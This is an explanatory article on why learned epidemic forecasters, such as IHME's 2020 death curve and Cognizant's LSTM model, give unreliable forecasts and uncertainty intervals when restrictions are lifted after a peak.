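# How reliable learned epidemic forecasters are in rarely seen conditions, such as the lifting of restrictions after a peak

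## What an epidemic forecaster learns from and what it is asked

Epidemic forecasting uses data on an outbreak to predict its later course, usually as counts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Hospitals use these forecasts to plan beds and staff, and governments consult them when they impose or lift non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are restrictions such as school closures, workplace closures and limits on gatherings. Many recent forecasters use machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the parameters of a flexible model until it reproduces past data. The reliability of the forecasts depends on how closely the future resembles those data, and the resemblance may be slight when a government lifts restrictions for the first time.

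That situation arose in spring 2020, when more than half of the world's population lived under strict social distancing (Di Domenico, Pullano and colleagues, *Impact of lockdown on COVID-19 epidemic in Île-de-France*, 2020). In many countries cases had peaked and begun to fall, and governments wanted to know what would happen if the lockdown ended. Modellers from several countries met online from 11 to 15 May to list what they would need to know before they could answer. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (Thompson, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2020) reports their discussion. Some groups used traditional epidemiological models to try to answer the question, and one company used a neural network. A later survey, *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, found that policymakers in rich and poor countries asked questions in the same order. They asked first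 about the size of the epidemic and the effect of restrictions, then about the peak and the demand for hospital care, and only later about the consequences of lifting restrictions. By the time they asked about lifting, the data held plenty of evidence on the effects of imposing restrictions but very little on the effects of removing them.

### The reproduction number and the compartmental model

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Above one, the outbreak grows. If the number falls below one and stays there, the outbreak eventually fades out. Thompson and colleagues give a simple expression for its value at time t:

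R(t) = (1 − i(t)) × (1 − p(t)) × R₀

Here R₀ is the reproduction number at the start, before immunity or restrictions, i(t) is the immune share of the population, and p(t) is the proportion by which the current control measures cut transmission. In the UK, estimates of R(t) dropped from roughly 2.5–4 in mid-March 2020 to below one under lockdown. If R₀ is 3, 5% of the population is immune and measures cut transmission by 70%, then R(t) = 0.95 × 0.3 × 3, or about 0.86, and cases fall. Without the measures, R(t) would be 2.85. Immunity alone would keep it below one only if more than two thirds of the population were immune (fewer, if the most sociable people catch the infection first). But p may not return to zero when the rules are lifted, since many people may continue to avoid contacts, so the effect of reopening depends largely on the value p takes then.

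Epidemiologists usually approach such questions with a compartmental model, which moves people between states by fixed equations. The common SEIR version has four states: susceptible (S), exposed, i.e. infected but not yet infectious (E), infectious (I) and recovered or otherwise removed (R, an unfortunate clash with the reproduction number). With N for the total population, the equations are:

- dS/dt = −β × S × I / N. Susceptible people become infected at a rate that depends on how many infectious people they can meet. The parameter β combines the frequency of contacts with the chance that a contact transmits the infection.
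- dE/dt = β × S × I / N − σ × E. The newly infected enter the exposed state and leave it at rate σ, so that they spend 1/σ days there on average.
- dI/dt = σ × E − γ × I. They are then infectious for 1/γ days on average.
- dR/dt = γ × I. After that they no longer infect anyone.

In this model R₀ equals β/γ. A modeller represents a lockdown by lowering β and a reopening by raising it. The equations hold in both cases, but they do not supply the new value of β, which is the central unknown in a reopening, so the modeller has to estimate or assume it. The advantage of a compartmental model is that this assumption sits in one named parameter, where others can find and dispute it.

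### What a learned forecaster does differently

A learned forecaster is a model whose predictions come mainly from parameters fitted to past outbreak data. Its inputs are typically the case counts of recent weeks, perhaps with data on people's movements and a stringency score, which measures how strict the restrictions are on a given day. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the model's output with what followed and changes the parameters to reduce the error. One common way to predict months ahead is to feed each day's output back in as the next day's input.

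The output is often a daily growth ratio, which is smoothed new cases today divided by smoothed new cases yesterday. The reproduction number instead counts infections per infected person rather than per day. In an SEIR model where people are on average exposed for three days and infectious for five, a steady growth ratio of 1.035 corresponds to a reproduction number of about 1.3, and a steady ratio of 0.97 corresponds to about 0.77.

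The two kinds of model overlap. Modellers fit β and γ to data as well, and the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes a class of hybrids that combine epidemiological equations with learned components. The important difference is how much each model must learn from data. The SEIR model fixes the form of the relation between current and new infections, whatever the value of β, whereas a purely learned forecaster must learn this relation from examples. But a learned forecaster can use search queries, mobility records or survey answers without a theory of how each relates to transmission. The survey also describes a difference in the "default scenario", the future that a prediction assumes. Users of mechanistic models state this scenario as explicit assumptions, while in a statistical model it is implicit in the historical data.

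This is harmless as long as the policy regime stays the same. A policy regime is a period with a given set of restrictions and the behaviour that goes with it, such as lockdown or reopening. For example, a forecaster might be trained on one country's data from February to April 2020. The days without restrictions all come from the start of the outbreak, when cases were few and the public had not yet changed its habits. The data also include days with strict restrictions and many cases, but none with loose restrictions after a peak. The combination of loose restrictions and high case counts in the preceding weeks therefore lies outside the training support, the range of conditions for which the training data contain enough similar examples.

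Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. The inputs may be new, as in the example, or they may look familiar while their relation to the outcome has changed. The same stringency score, for instance, can go with different behaviour in June than in March. Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, regard such changes as a main obstacle to learned models of epidemics, because behaviour, immunity, policy and reporting all alter the process that generates the data. They warn that models with a good record on past data can give "confidently inaccurate predictions" in new periods or places. They trained their own model, CAPE, on 17 diseases before adapting it to particular outbreaks. This widens the range of conditions in the training data but does not guarantee that the range includes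 a given reopening.

### Forecasts, scenario projections and their intervals

A forecast predicts what will happen. A scenario projection predicts what would happen if stated assumptions about policy, behaviour or the virus came true, so it can answer a question such as "What happens if the lockdown ends?" *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) sets out this distinction and adds that forecasts rest on assumptions too. A forecast's stated uncertainty should include doubt about future policy and behaviour. In a scenario projection, the modeller fixes some of these conditions, and the stated uncertainty covers only the rest. A modeller can turn projections into a forecast by giving each scenario a probability, provided that the scenarios together span the important unknowns.

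Terminology varies. Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London, whose talk is summarised in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, used "projection" for an extrapolation under unchanged conditions and "scenario" for one under changed conditions. The conditions a prediction assumes matter more than its label, because they determine how to judge it afterwards. If a prediction assumed that contacts would return to half their former level and they returned to 80%, its error is weak evidence about the quality of the model.

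Forecasts rarely reach beyond a few weeks. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of six-month projections for the United States, attributes this partly to uncertainty about how human action will affect transmission. Longer projections therefore need to state the scenario they assume. A learned forecaster will produce a number for a new scenario as readily as for an old one. But *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) points out that any such number depends on assumptions about how the intervention changes transmission, behaviour and the reporting of cases. These assumptions are often unstated, and it may be impossible to check them against the data.

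Most modern forecasts come with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals, so a good set of 95% intervals has coverage near 95%. Very wide intervals can have high coverage without being informative, so evaluators also use the interval score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to how far outside it the outcome fell. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times that distance.

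Coverage also depends on which outcomes go into the average. Suppose a model produces 1,000 prediction intervals at the 95% level, 950 for weeks under lockdown and 50 for weeks after it. If 940 of the lockdown intervals and 10 of the later ones contain the outcome, coverage is exactly 95%, although four in five intervals failed after the lockdown. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes marginal coverage, which is an average over all situations, from conditional coverage, which has to hold in each one. A government about to reopen needs conditional coverage, but no method can guarantee it for all situations without assumptions about the data.

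### Noise and ignorance

An interval has to allow for both noise in the outcome and ignorance about the rule that produces it. Researchers call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. The noise remains even with the right rule and the right parameters, because chance decides whom an infected person meets. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but looking up the answer can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

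The two add up in a simple way. Write y for the outcome, x for the inputs, D for the training data and θ for the parameters. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use the standard decomposition of the variance:

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

The outer mean and variance are taken over the parameter values that remain plausible after training. The first term is the noise variance under each plausible rule, averaged over the rules. The second is the disagreement between the rules, measured as the variance of their expected outcomes. Suppose two rules fit the lockdown data equally well, and both imply a daily growth ratio of 0.97 under lockdown with a standard deviation of 0.015. Their expected outcomes are the same, so the second term is zero. For the weeks after restrictions are lifted, one rule implies a ratio of 1.00 and the other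 1.07. The noise still has a standard deviation of 0.015, but the disagreement contributes a standard deviation of 0.035, which raises the total to about 0.038.

This is why a lack of data from unfamiliar conditions should increase only the uncertainty about which rules the epidemic follows. More rules remain consistent with the data, but infection itself is no more random. The randomness may also change, for instance if large gatherings resume and single events infect dozens of people, but that results from a change in the epidemic rather than from the lack of data.

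Some models do report more uncertainty when the data differ from what they were trained on. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), a model trained on one group of patients and applied to another gave estimates of ignorance that were 21% to 47% higher in the new group, depending on the measure of disease. Its noise estimates changed by less than 10%. But Haußmann and colleagues stress that whether reported uncertainty rises under such a shift depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for new cases drawn from the same source as the old ones.

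Methods that estimate a model's ignorance can miss unusual combinations of features, as a test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained 17 methods on the chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether the estimated ignorance was higher for red wines. Most methods separated the two almost perfectly, because red wines lie far from white ones in the data. The researchers then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, so that the reds stood out by unusual combinations of features. The best method then scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and the two methods that had done best in the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55. Loose restrictions after a peak are an unusual combination of this sort. The second term of the formula also has a more basic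 limit, because it measures disagreement only among the rules that the model can express. If those rules all share a wrong assumption, they may agree closely on a wrong forecast.

### Why intervals widen when cases grow

An interval after reopening may be wide only because the model predicts growth, not because the method has picked up the unfamiliar conditions. A constant daily growth ratio g multiplies cases by g⁹⁰ over 90 days, so the same error in g produces a wider interval when g is larger. The table applies the same error, plus or minus 0.015, to a growing and a shrinking epidemic.

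| Daily growth ratio | Low end after 90 days | Centre | High end | From 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.035 ± 0.015 | × 5.9 | × 22 | × 81 | 5,900 to 81,000 |
| 0.97 ± 0.015 | × 0.016 | × 0.064 | × 0.26 | 16 to 260 |

Measured in daily cases, the interval for the growing epidemic is about 300 times as wide as the one for the shrinking epidemic, although the ratio is equally uncertain in both rows. In relative terms, the shrinking epidemic has the slightly wider interval, with a high end 16 times its low end, compared with 14 times for the growing epidemic.

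The calculation assumes that the error is the same every day, as it would be if the rule were wrong. Independent daily errors of the same size would largely cancel, and the growing epidemic would end at roughly 19 to 25 times its initial level instead of 6 to 81. A small persistent error about the new regime therefore makes a three-month forecast far less accurate than daily noise in the growth ratio does.

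Better data do not remove the problem. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a compartmental model to artificial data without noise or gaps, and small differences in the parameters still produced diverging trajectories. Chance in transmission also compounds. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022) show in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* that the variance of future infections grows with the square of their expected number, even when all parameters are known exactly. The rule that only ignorance should grow therefore applies to the growth ratio on a given day, before compounding, and a model's uncertainty under lockdown and after lifting should be compared on that ratio. If that isn't possible, comparing cases on a logarithmic scale at the same horizon removes most of the effect of predicted growth.

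## The IHME death curve and the reopening of US states in May 2020

On 26 March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, began publishing projections of COVID-19 deaths for US states. It had developed the model to help the university's hospitals plan for a surge, but within days the White House was citing it. The model was a simple learned forecaster that fitted a curve of fixed shape to reported deaths, with no equations for infection. IHME replaced it on 4 May, as states were reopening, and the new projection of the national death toll was nearly double the previous one.

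### How the curve works

IHME called its program CurveFit. The technical appendix to its April paper, *Appendix B*, gives the formula for the cumulative death rate in one place:

D(t) = (p / 2) × (1 + erf(α × (t − β)))

Here t is the number of days since the death rate passed 0.31 per million, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The level p is the final death rate, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply they rise and fall. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve, which is a Gaussian or bell curve:

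D′(t) = (p × α / √π) × exp(−α² × (t − β)²)

A place early in its epidemic has too few deaths to estimate when they will peak, so IHME inferred the date from social distancing. It counted the days a place had spent above the threshold without each restriction, such as school closures or a stay-at-home order, and combined these counts into one weighted number. From 17 April, the weights came from mobile-phone data on how much each restriction reduced movement. IHME then added 21 days, the typical delay between closure and peak, and scaled the result so that Wuhan's value was 1. The peak day β is this scaled value times a multiplier.

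IHME used a mixed-effects model, in which each place's multiplier is an average shared by all places plus a local deviation, and α and p have a similar structure. IHME estimated the multiplier from places that had already peaked and used it as a starting assumption for the others. The predicted peak date for a state with few deaths therefore depended largely on epidemics elsewhere.

At the first release, only Wuhan had passed its peak. IHME (2020) announced that seven regions of Italy and Spain had also peaked by 5 April. The April paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, used 13 places that had peaked by 14 April, including two counties in Washington State. It attributes all these peaks to strict social distancing. None of the 13 could show what happens to deaths once a government lifts its restrictions.

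### Why projected deaths had to fall

On a bell curve, the ratio of one day's deaths to the previous day's drops below one at the peak and then keeps dropping. From day t to day t + 1 it equals exp(−α² × (2(t − β) + 1)), so deaths fall by a larger proportion each day. In a compartmental model, by contrast, infections and later deaths shrink by a roughly constant proportion each day if contacts stay the same and few people are immune. The table compares the two for an invented epidemic, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 days and a constant daily ratio of 0.97.

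| Days after the peak | Bell curve, share of peak deaths | Constant ratio, share of peak deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61% | 65% |
| 28 | 14% | 43% |
| 42 | 1.1% | 28% |
| 56 | 0.03% | 18% |

The bell curve and the constant decline are hard to tell apart for two weeks. But after the peak, the bell curve adds only about 17 times the peak day's deaths, compared with about 32 times for the constant decline. A projection based on the bell curve can therefore be far too low even if every restriction stays in place.

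IHME noticed that many real peaks were flatter or more lopsided than a bell curve. From 17 April, for places with at least 18 days of data, it fitted a weighted sum of 13 identical bell curves, with peaks spaced two days apart from 12 days before the originally estimated peak to 12 days after it. The sum could follow a long plateau or a slow initial decline. But from the thirteenth day after the estimated peak, all 13 curves are falling. Because the weights cannot be negative, the sum falls too, so no choice of parameters can produce a second wave in July.

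The distancing measure recorded when restrictions began, and the forecasts assumed that they would stay, so it did not account for reopening. In a description of the method for forecasters, Aleksandr Aravkin of IHME explains that the team chose a fixed shape for the curve because it made long-term forecasts feasible and stable, and that this shape "required social distancing to stay in place". Reviewers at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, in *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, also noted that the approach limited the model's ability to capture slow declines and resurgences.

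### Intervals from curvature and from past errors

For the first ten days, IHME derived its intervals from the curvature of the fit, which is how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move from their best values. If a small change in β makes the curve miss the data badly, the data determine β well and the interval is narrow. The estimated variance of the shared parameters is (JᵀΣ⁻¹J)⁻¹, where J holds the sensitivity of the curve to each parameter and Σ describes the noise. To this IHME added the variation between places. The calculation assumes a bell curve, so the intervals include uncertainty about which bell curve fits but not the possibility that the epidemic follows a curve of another shape.

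These intervals failed almost at once. Statisticians outside IHME compared the model's predictions of the next day's deaths in each state with the reported deaths. As many as 70% of the reported numbers fell outside the initial model's 95% intervals, when about 5% should have. Reopening did not cause this, since the states were still imposing restrictions. It may be partly because IHME's simulated curves, as the appendix describes them, were versions of the average trend and so left out the daily noise in death reports.

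On 5 April IHME changed the method. For each place it hid all the data after the first day, fitted the model, predicted the hidden days and recorded the errors. It then repeated this with two days of data, three days, and so on. It measured the errors as differences in the logarithm of daily deaths, which makes them proportional. It pooled the errors from all places and calculated their standard deviation for each combination of days of data and forecast horizon. To simulate one possible future, it drew a single random number, multiplied it by the standard deviation for each horizon and shifted the central curve by the results.

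This was an improvement because it tested the model on data it had not seen. In the appendix table, the standard deviation for the next day falls from 1.00 with one day of data to 0.31 with 33 days. With 20 days of data, it rises from 0.40 for the next day to 0.61 for two weeks ahead. At 0.61, the 95% interval runs from less than a third of the central prediction to 3.3 times it.

The effect on the published intervals was mixed. Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH* reprinted IHME's notes comparing the releases of 2 and 5 April. The interval for deaths on the peak day widened from 1,216–4,136 to 1,282–7,703. The interval for total deaths in the first wave narrowed from 39,966–177,866 to 49,431–136,401, although other parts of the model also changed.

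The table groups these errors by the amount of data and the forecast horizon, but not by policy regime. The hidden days came from places that were tightening or keeping restrictions, so the errors measure how well the curve predicts deaths in those conditions. If the curve would fail badly after reopening, the table can't show it until some place reopens and its deaths respond. Even then, pooling would mix the few new errors with many old ones.

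Other features of the method also made the intervals for late summer too narrow. IHME held the error constant beyond the last observed horizon. The longest horizon in the printed table is 33 days, while 4 August was 97 days after 29 April. The method used the spread of the errors but not their mean, so a tendency to predict too few deaths did not move the interval upwards. Because the errors were proportional, the interval also shrank as the central curve fell towards zero. In the invented example above, the bell curve stands at 1.1% of peak deaths after 42 days. Multiplying by 3.3 puts the top of the interval at 3.7%, far below the 28% that a steady decline would give.

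### The revision of 4 May and the toll in August

The last projection from the death curve alone, which the World Economic Forum (2020) dates to 29 April, was 72,433 US deaths by 4 August, with an interval of 59,343 to 114,228 (International Business Times). On 4 May, IHME (2020) raised the projection to 134,475, with an interval of 95,092 to 242,890. It had combined the death curve with a disease transmission model that accounted for mobility, testing, population density and temperature. The hybrid model could represent a resurgence if contacts increased.

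By 4 August the actual toll was 156,311 according to the CDC's *Cases in the U.S* (2020), and 156,668 according to the Johns Hopkins count in Medical Xpress' *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours* (2020). The table uses the CDC figure and adds the next revision, from IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020).

| Release | Model | Projected deaths by 4 August | 95% interval | Contains 156,311? |
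|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Curve | 72,433 | 59,343–114,228 | No, 42,083 too low |
| 4 May | Hybrid | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 | Yes |
| 10 May | Hybrid | 137,184 | 102,783–223,489 | Yes |

The interval score, where lower is better, is about 1.74 million for the April interval and 148,000 for the 4 May interval. The later interval was almost three times as wide, which adds to the score, but the extra width reduced the penalty for missing the outcome by more.

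Cumulative totals make the April projection look better than it was, because most of the deaths it included had already happened. The country passed 60,000 deaths on 29 April, already above the lower bound of the projection's interval. The central projection implied about 12,000 further deaths over more than three months, but about 96,000 followed, nearly eight times as many. On 4 May, when Johns Hopkins had counted about 68,000 deaths according to GeekWire, the hybrid model projected about 66,000 more, and about 88,000 followed.

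The hybrid's state projections can be checked against the same CDC count. For New York, which had already been through most of its first wave, IHME projected 32,132 deaths, and the count was 32,429 for the state and city combined. For Georgia it projected 4,913, and the count was 3,921. For Texas it projected 3,632, and the count was 7,261, twice as many. All three counts fell inside their projected intervals, but the Texas interval ran from 1,470 to 10,721, so a planner there could not have used it to judge whether the coming wave would be small or large. Three states and one national total are also far too few outcomes to establish the coverage of the hybrid's intervals.

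### A new model or eased restrictions?

In its release, IHME attributed the increase to rising mobility and the expected easing of restrictions in 31 states by 11 May. Its director, Christopher Murray, blamed "premature relaxation of social distancing" in comments to CNN, which reported the change in *Key coronavirus model doubles projected US deaths to 134,000*. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this explanation a "convenient excuse". It argued that IHME had doubled the estimate because the old one was plainly wrong, and pointed out that the new model still projected falling daily deaths in states that had eased restrictions.

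That last observation is not conclusive, because easing can slow a decline without reversing it. But the old projection had failed before reopening could have had much effect, as the commentary said. By its count, 72,050 people had died by 5 May, within 400 of the figure projected for August. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so most of these people had caught the virus while the restrictions were in force.

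IHME's notes on the update, reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington’s Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), also gave a fuller account than its headline. They describe the increase as the combined effect of changes to the death model and the inclusion of mobility and policy. The revised death model estimated longer peaks and slower declines in many places. CNN reported that this accounted for part of the increases of 7,800 deaths in New York and 8,800 in New Jersey.

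The European projections published on the same day rose even though IHME had not yet applied the hybrid model to them, so they give a rough idea of how much the revised curve contributed.

| Country | Previous projection | 4 May | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 27,100 | 40,555 | 50% |
| Germany | 6,922 | 8,543 | 23% |
| France | 25,096 | 28,859 | 15% |
| Italy | 27,777 | 31,458 | 13% |
| Spain | 25,231 | 27,727 | 10% |
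| United States (hybrid) | 72,433 | 134,475 | 86% |

The five European totals together rose by 22%. If the revised curve and newer data had raised the US total by the same proportion, they would account for about 16,000 of the 62,000 additional deaths, or 36,000 if the US total had risen by the same percentage as the British one. The comparison is crude because the countries were at different stages of their epidemics, but it suggests that a substantial part of the US increase was a correction to the old curve. When IHME extended the hybrid model to Europe in a later update, the British projection rose only from 40,555 to 43,479.

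Easing may not account for all of the remainder. The hybrid also changed how transmission responded to temperature and testing, and mobility had begun to rise before governments lifted their orders. To isolate the effect of easing, IHME would have had to run the hybrid twice on the same data, once with the expected increase in contacts and once without it. The 4 May release gives only one set of projections, which assumed that the mandates then in force would stay until infections were very low, so it did not cover the further reopening that summer.

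### Forecast or conditional projection?

Epidemiologists had objected to the model before any state reopened. On 14 April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) described it in *Caution Warranted* as a statistical model with "no epidemiologic basis". They compared it to Farr's law, the nineteenth-century idea that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve, and warned that real epidemics would depart from that shape, for example through second waves after restrictions ended. They also doubted that distancing would have the same effect everywhere, since China had acted after only 17 deaths. They wrote that the model's intervals, though already broad, would have to be wider to allow for errors in the data, the form of the model and the assumptions about policy.

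The philosopher Andrew Schroeder (2021) argues in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that critics who judged the early April model by the actual death toll misread it. Its web page was headed "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The model assumed stay-at-home orders, closed schools and businesses, and severe travel limits in every state, including those that had not yet imposed them. On this reading, IHME projected what would happen under full distancing, which never occurred, so the projection cannot be refuted by the fact that the country had 107,000 deaths by the end of May instead of the projected 60,000 or so. Schroeder adds that the projection was reasonable, since Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had some 9,000 deaths in its first wave.

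Schroeder also reports evidence against this reading. IHME referred to forecasts in its documentation, and the model's purpose was to help hospitals prepare for the patients they would actually receive. When critics attacked the results, Murray replied, "We were willing to make a forecast." He also expressed surprise that most states had not adopted the measures the model assumed, which suggests that IHME had expected them to.

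IHME stated the assumption publicly and often. It warned in its 5 April release that the epidemic would change "dramatically for the worse" if people relaxed, and it wrote in the April paper that the projections did not yet include a resurgence. Read as projections conditional on that assumption, the model's results cannot be faulted for missing the effects of reopening. But the model also did badly where conditions were close to those it assumed. Jewell and colleagues quote two projections for New York, which had already closed its schools and non-essential businesses: 10,243 deaths (5,167 to 26,444) on 27 March and 15,546 (8,016 to 22,255) three days later. Even without the city's probable cases, the state had 27,803 deaths by August, above the upper limit of both intervals. France was also still under lockdown when IHME raised its projection from 22,555 in the April paper to 28,859 on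 4 May.

Whichever reading is right, the curve could not be used to predict what reopening would do. Schroeder considers it a misuse that the White House cited the model to support a short extension of distancing, which was far weaker than the measures the model assumed. But IHME had encouraged such uses. GeekWire reports that, until its 4 May revision, IHME also projected dates on which restrictions should be lifted. It derived those dates from a curve in which lifting restrictions could not raise deaths.

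## A neural network asked to lift all restrictions: Cognizant's model of May 2020

The IHME death curve had no input that a user could change to represent reopening. In May 2020, a team from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin put online a learned forecaster that had such an input. Visitors chose a country and moved a slider to favor either fewer cases or fewer restrictions. The site then displayed a schedule of restrictions and the predicted cases, with a grey band for the uncertainty. With the slider set fully toward fewer restrictions, the schedule ended nearly all of them at once.

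*From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon et al., 2020) describes the model and applies it to Italy. The forecast's uncertainty band stayed narrow under strict rules and widened greatly with almost no rules. A reliable forecaster's band should widen in conditions outside its training data, but this one would have widened even if the model had learned the effect of lifting restrictions as well as it had learned that of lockdown. There are also several reasons to think the band was still too narrow.

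### Two networks multiplied together

The data came from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which recorded each day's restrictions and confirmed cases in most countries. The team used eight restrictions, covering schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, leaving home, internal movement and international travel. Each has a level from 0 (no measures) to 2, 3 or 4 (the strictest version).

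The model predicts a daily growth ratio with a correction for immunity:

Rₙ = (zₙ / zₙ₋₁) × P / (P − yₙ₋₁)

Here zₙ is the average number of new cases per day over the week ending on day n, P is the population, and yₙ₋₁ is the number of cases recorded up to the day before. This is not the reproduction number, despite the letter R. The correction treats everyone with a recorded infection as immune. In a country of 60 million with 240,000 recorded cases, it changes the ratio by only 0.4%.

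Two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) produce the prediction. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of the memory to erase, how much of the new input to add and how much to pass on. One LSTM reads the levels of the eight restrictions over the past 21 days, written Aₙ. The other reads the growth ratios of the same 21 days, written rₙ. The model then combines their outputs, g and h:

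R̂ₙ = (1 − g(Aₙ)) × h(rₙ)

The value g, between 0 and 1, is the proportion by which restrictions cut growth, and h is the growth that the recent trend would otherwise give. If h is 1.2 and g is 0.2, the predicted ratio is 0.96. The formula resembles Thompson and colleagues' expression for R(t), with g in place of p. Unlike the constant R₀, however, h depends on recent growth, which earlier restrictions have already lowered.

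The team also ensured that g never falls when a restriction becomes stricter, by making all the parameters of that network non-negative except one in its last layer. Given the same recent trend, lifting a restriction can therefore never reduce the next day's predicted ratio. This assumption is sensible when data are few, and it lets the model predict that cases will rise again after reopening, which the IHME curve could not do. But it fixes only the direction of the effect, so the model still has to learn the size from data in which governments had mostly been imposing restrictions.

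Training minimised only the error in the next day's ratio. For longer forecasts, of up to 180 days, the user supplies a schedule of restrictions, and the program feeds each predicted ratio back in as the newest input. After the first 21 days, every ratio h receives is one of the model's own predictions.

Cognizant's team avoided a compartmental model because it needed millions of predictions a day for hundreds of countries and regions, and considered epidemiological models too slow and too specific for that, according to its slides for the International Telecommunication Union, *Pandemic Resilience Use Case* (2021). The team also expected the data to contain all the interactions between restrictions, "if enough good data" existed, but in May 2020 there was not enough good data on reopening.

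### The test of 7 to 20 May

To test the predictor, Miikkulainen and colleagues trained it on data up to 6 May 2020 and used it to predict cases over the following 14 days in the 20 countries with the most cases. They compared it with four standard methods, averaging over ten training runs. Their main measure was the error in a country's total cases over the 14 days, divided by the actual total.

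| Method | Error in the 14-day total | Error in the next day's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The two LSTMs | 0.42 | 0.510 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 0.71 | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.512 |
| Simple neural network | 2.47 | 0.769 |

The predicted two-week total was thus wrong by 42% on average, compared with 64% for the linear model. The LSTMs were barely better than a random forest at predicting the next day, yet their error over two weeks was less than half as large. Linear regression was the worst for the next day but second best over two weeks. Next-day accuracy is evidently a poor guide to accuracy once a model receives its own predictions as input, and the training procedure optimized only next-day accuracy.

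This test also could not show much about lifting restrictions. The paper estimates a delay of roughly two weeks between infection and a recorded case, so most cases recorded by 20 May came from infections before about 6 May. Even if a country had reopened on the first day of the test, reopening would hardly have affected its case counts by the last day.

The 180-day forecasts had even less support. The team trained a version on data up to 17 April and plotted forecasts for four countries. These matched recorded cases well for the two weeks that could be compared. After that, forecast cases fell to zero if strict rules continued. Without restrictions, they rose steeply and later declined as the population became immune. The paper calls these trajectories "meaningful", but the eventual decline follows from the formula's correction for immunity, so it is not evidence that the network had learned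 what happens without restrictions.

### Networks that choose restrictions

The team built the predictor so that they could try out policies on it instead of in the real world. A second kind of network, which they call a prescriptor, takes the growth ratios of the past 21 days and recommends a level for each of the eight restrictions. Nobody knows the best policy for each situation, so the team had no correct answers to train on and evolved prescriptors instead.

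The program began with 250 prescriptors with random parameters and ran each one for 180 simulated days in the 20 countries with the most deaths. Every day, the prescriptor set the restrictions and the predictor gave it the next growth ratio. Each prescriptor got two scores, the average number of predicted cases and the average total of its restriction levels, a rough proxy for economic cost. The program kept the best prescriptors, mixed the parameters of the good ones, changed some parameters at random and repeated the process for 110 generations. Multiplying these numbers gives about 99 million daily predictions.

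The result is a Pareto front, a set of prescriptors that no other prescriptor found could beat on one score without doing worse on the other. Each position on the website's slider corresponded to one of these prescriptors. The evolved policies tended to keep schools and workplaces restricted while lifting other measures, and some opened and closed workplaces in alternate weeks. The predictor therefore had to evaluate policies that governments had rarely or never tried, and evolution can favour policies that seem successful only because the predictor is wrong about them.

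### A Gaussian process for the errors

The two LSTMs give a single number for each day. To add uncertainty, the team used a method called RIO, short for residual estimation with an input/output kernel. A residual is the observed growth ratio minus the predicted one. RIO fits a Gaussian process to the residuals of the training days. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function whose uncertainty grows away from the data, up to a limit set in advance. It relies on a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two days, and assumes that similar days have similar errors. For a new day, RIO calculates:

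- expected error = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹e
- variance of the error = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

The vector e holds the past errors, the matrix K holds the similarities among the training days, and the vector k holds the similarities between those days and the new day. The number k₀ is the new day's similarity to itself, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. If the new day resembles many training days, the second term of the variance is large, so the uncertainty is small. If it resembles none, k and the expected error are close to zero, and the variance is close to its maximum, k₀.

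RIO's uncertainty therefore increases in unfamiliar conditions, as it should for a reopening. But RIO sets the limit on that uncertainty by fitting errors from past days, when restrictions were mostly tightening or constant. If errors are several times larger after restrictions are lifted, its uncertainty estimate will not reflect that. RIO also uses the same noise variance σ² under every policy, so it cannot represent an epidemic that becomes more erratic when large gatherings resume.

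The kernel adds two similarities, one between the LSTMs' internal states and one between the predicted growth ratios. So a day with unusual restrictions but an ordinary predicted ratio still counts as partly familiar.

RIO gives a range for one day only. For longer forecasts, the team ran 100 simulations (rollouts). On each simulated day, the program drew a random ratio from RIO's normal distribution and fed it back in place of the model's own prediction. The grey band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the 100 results.

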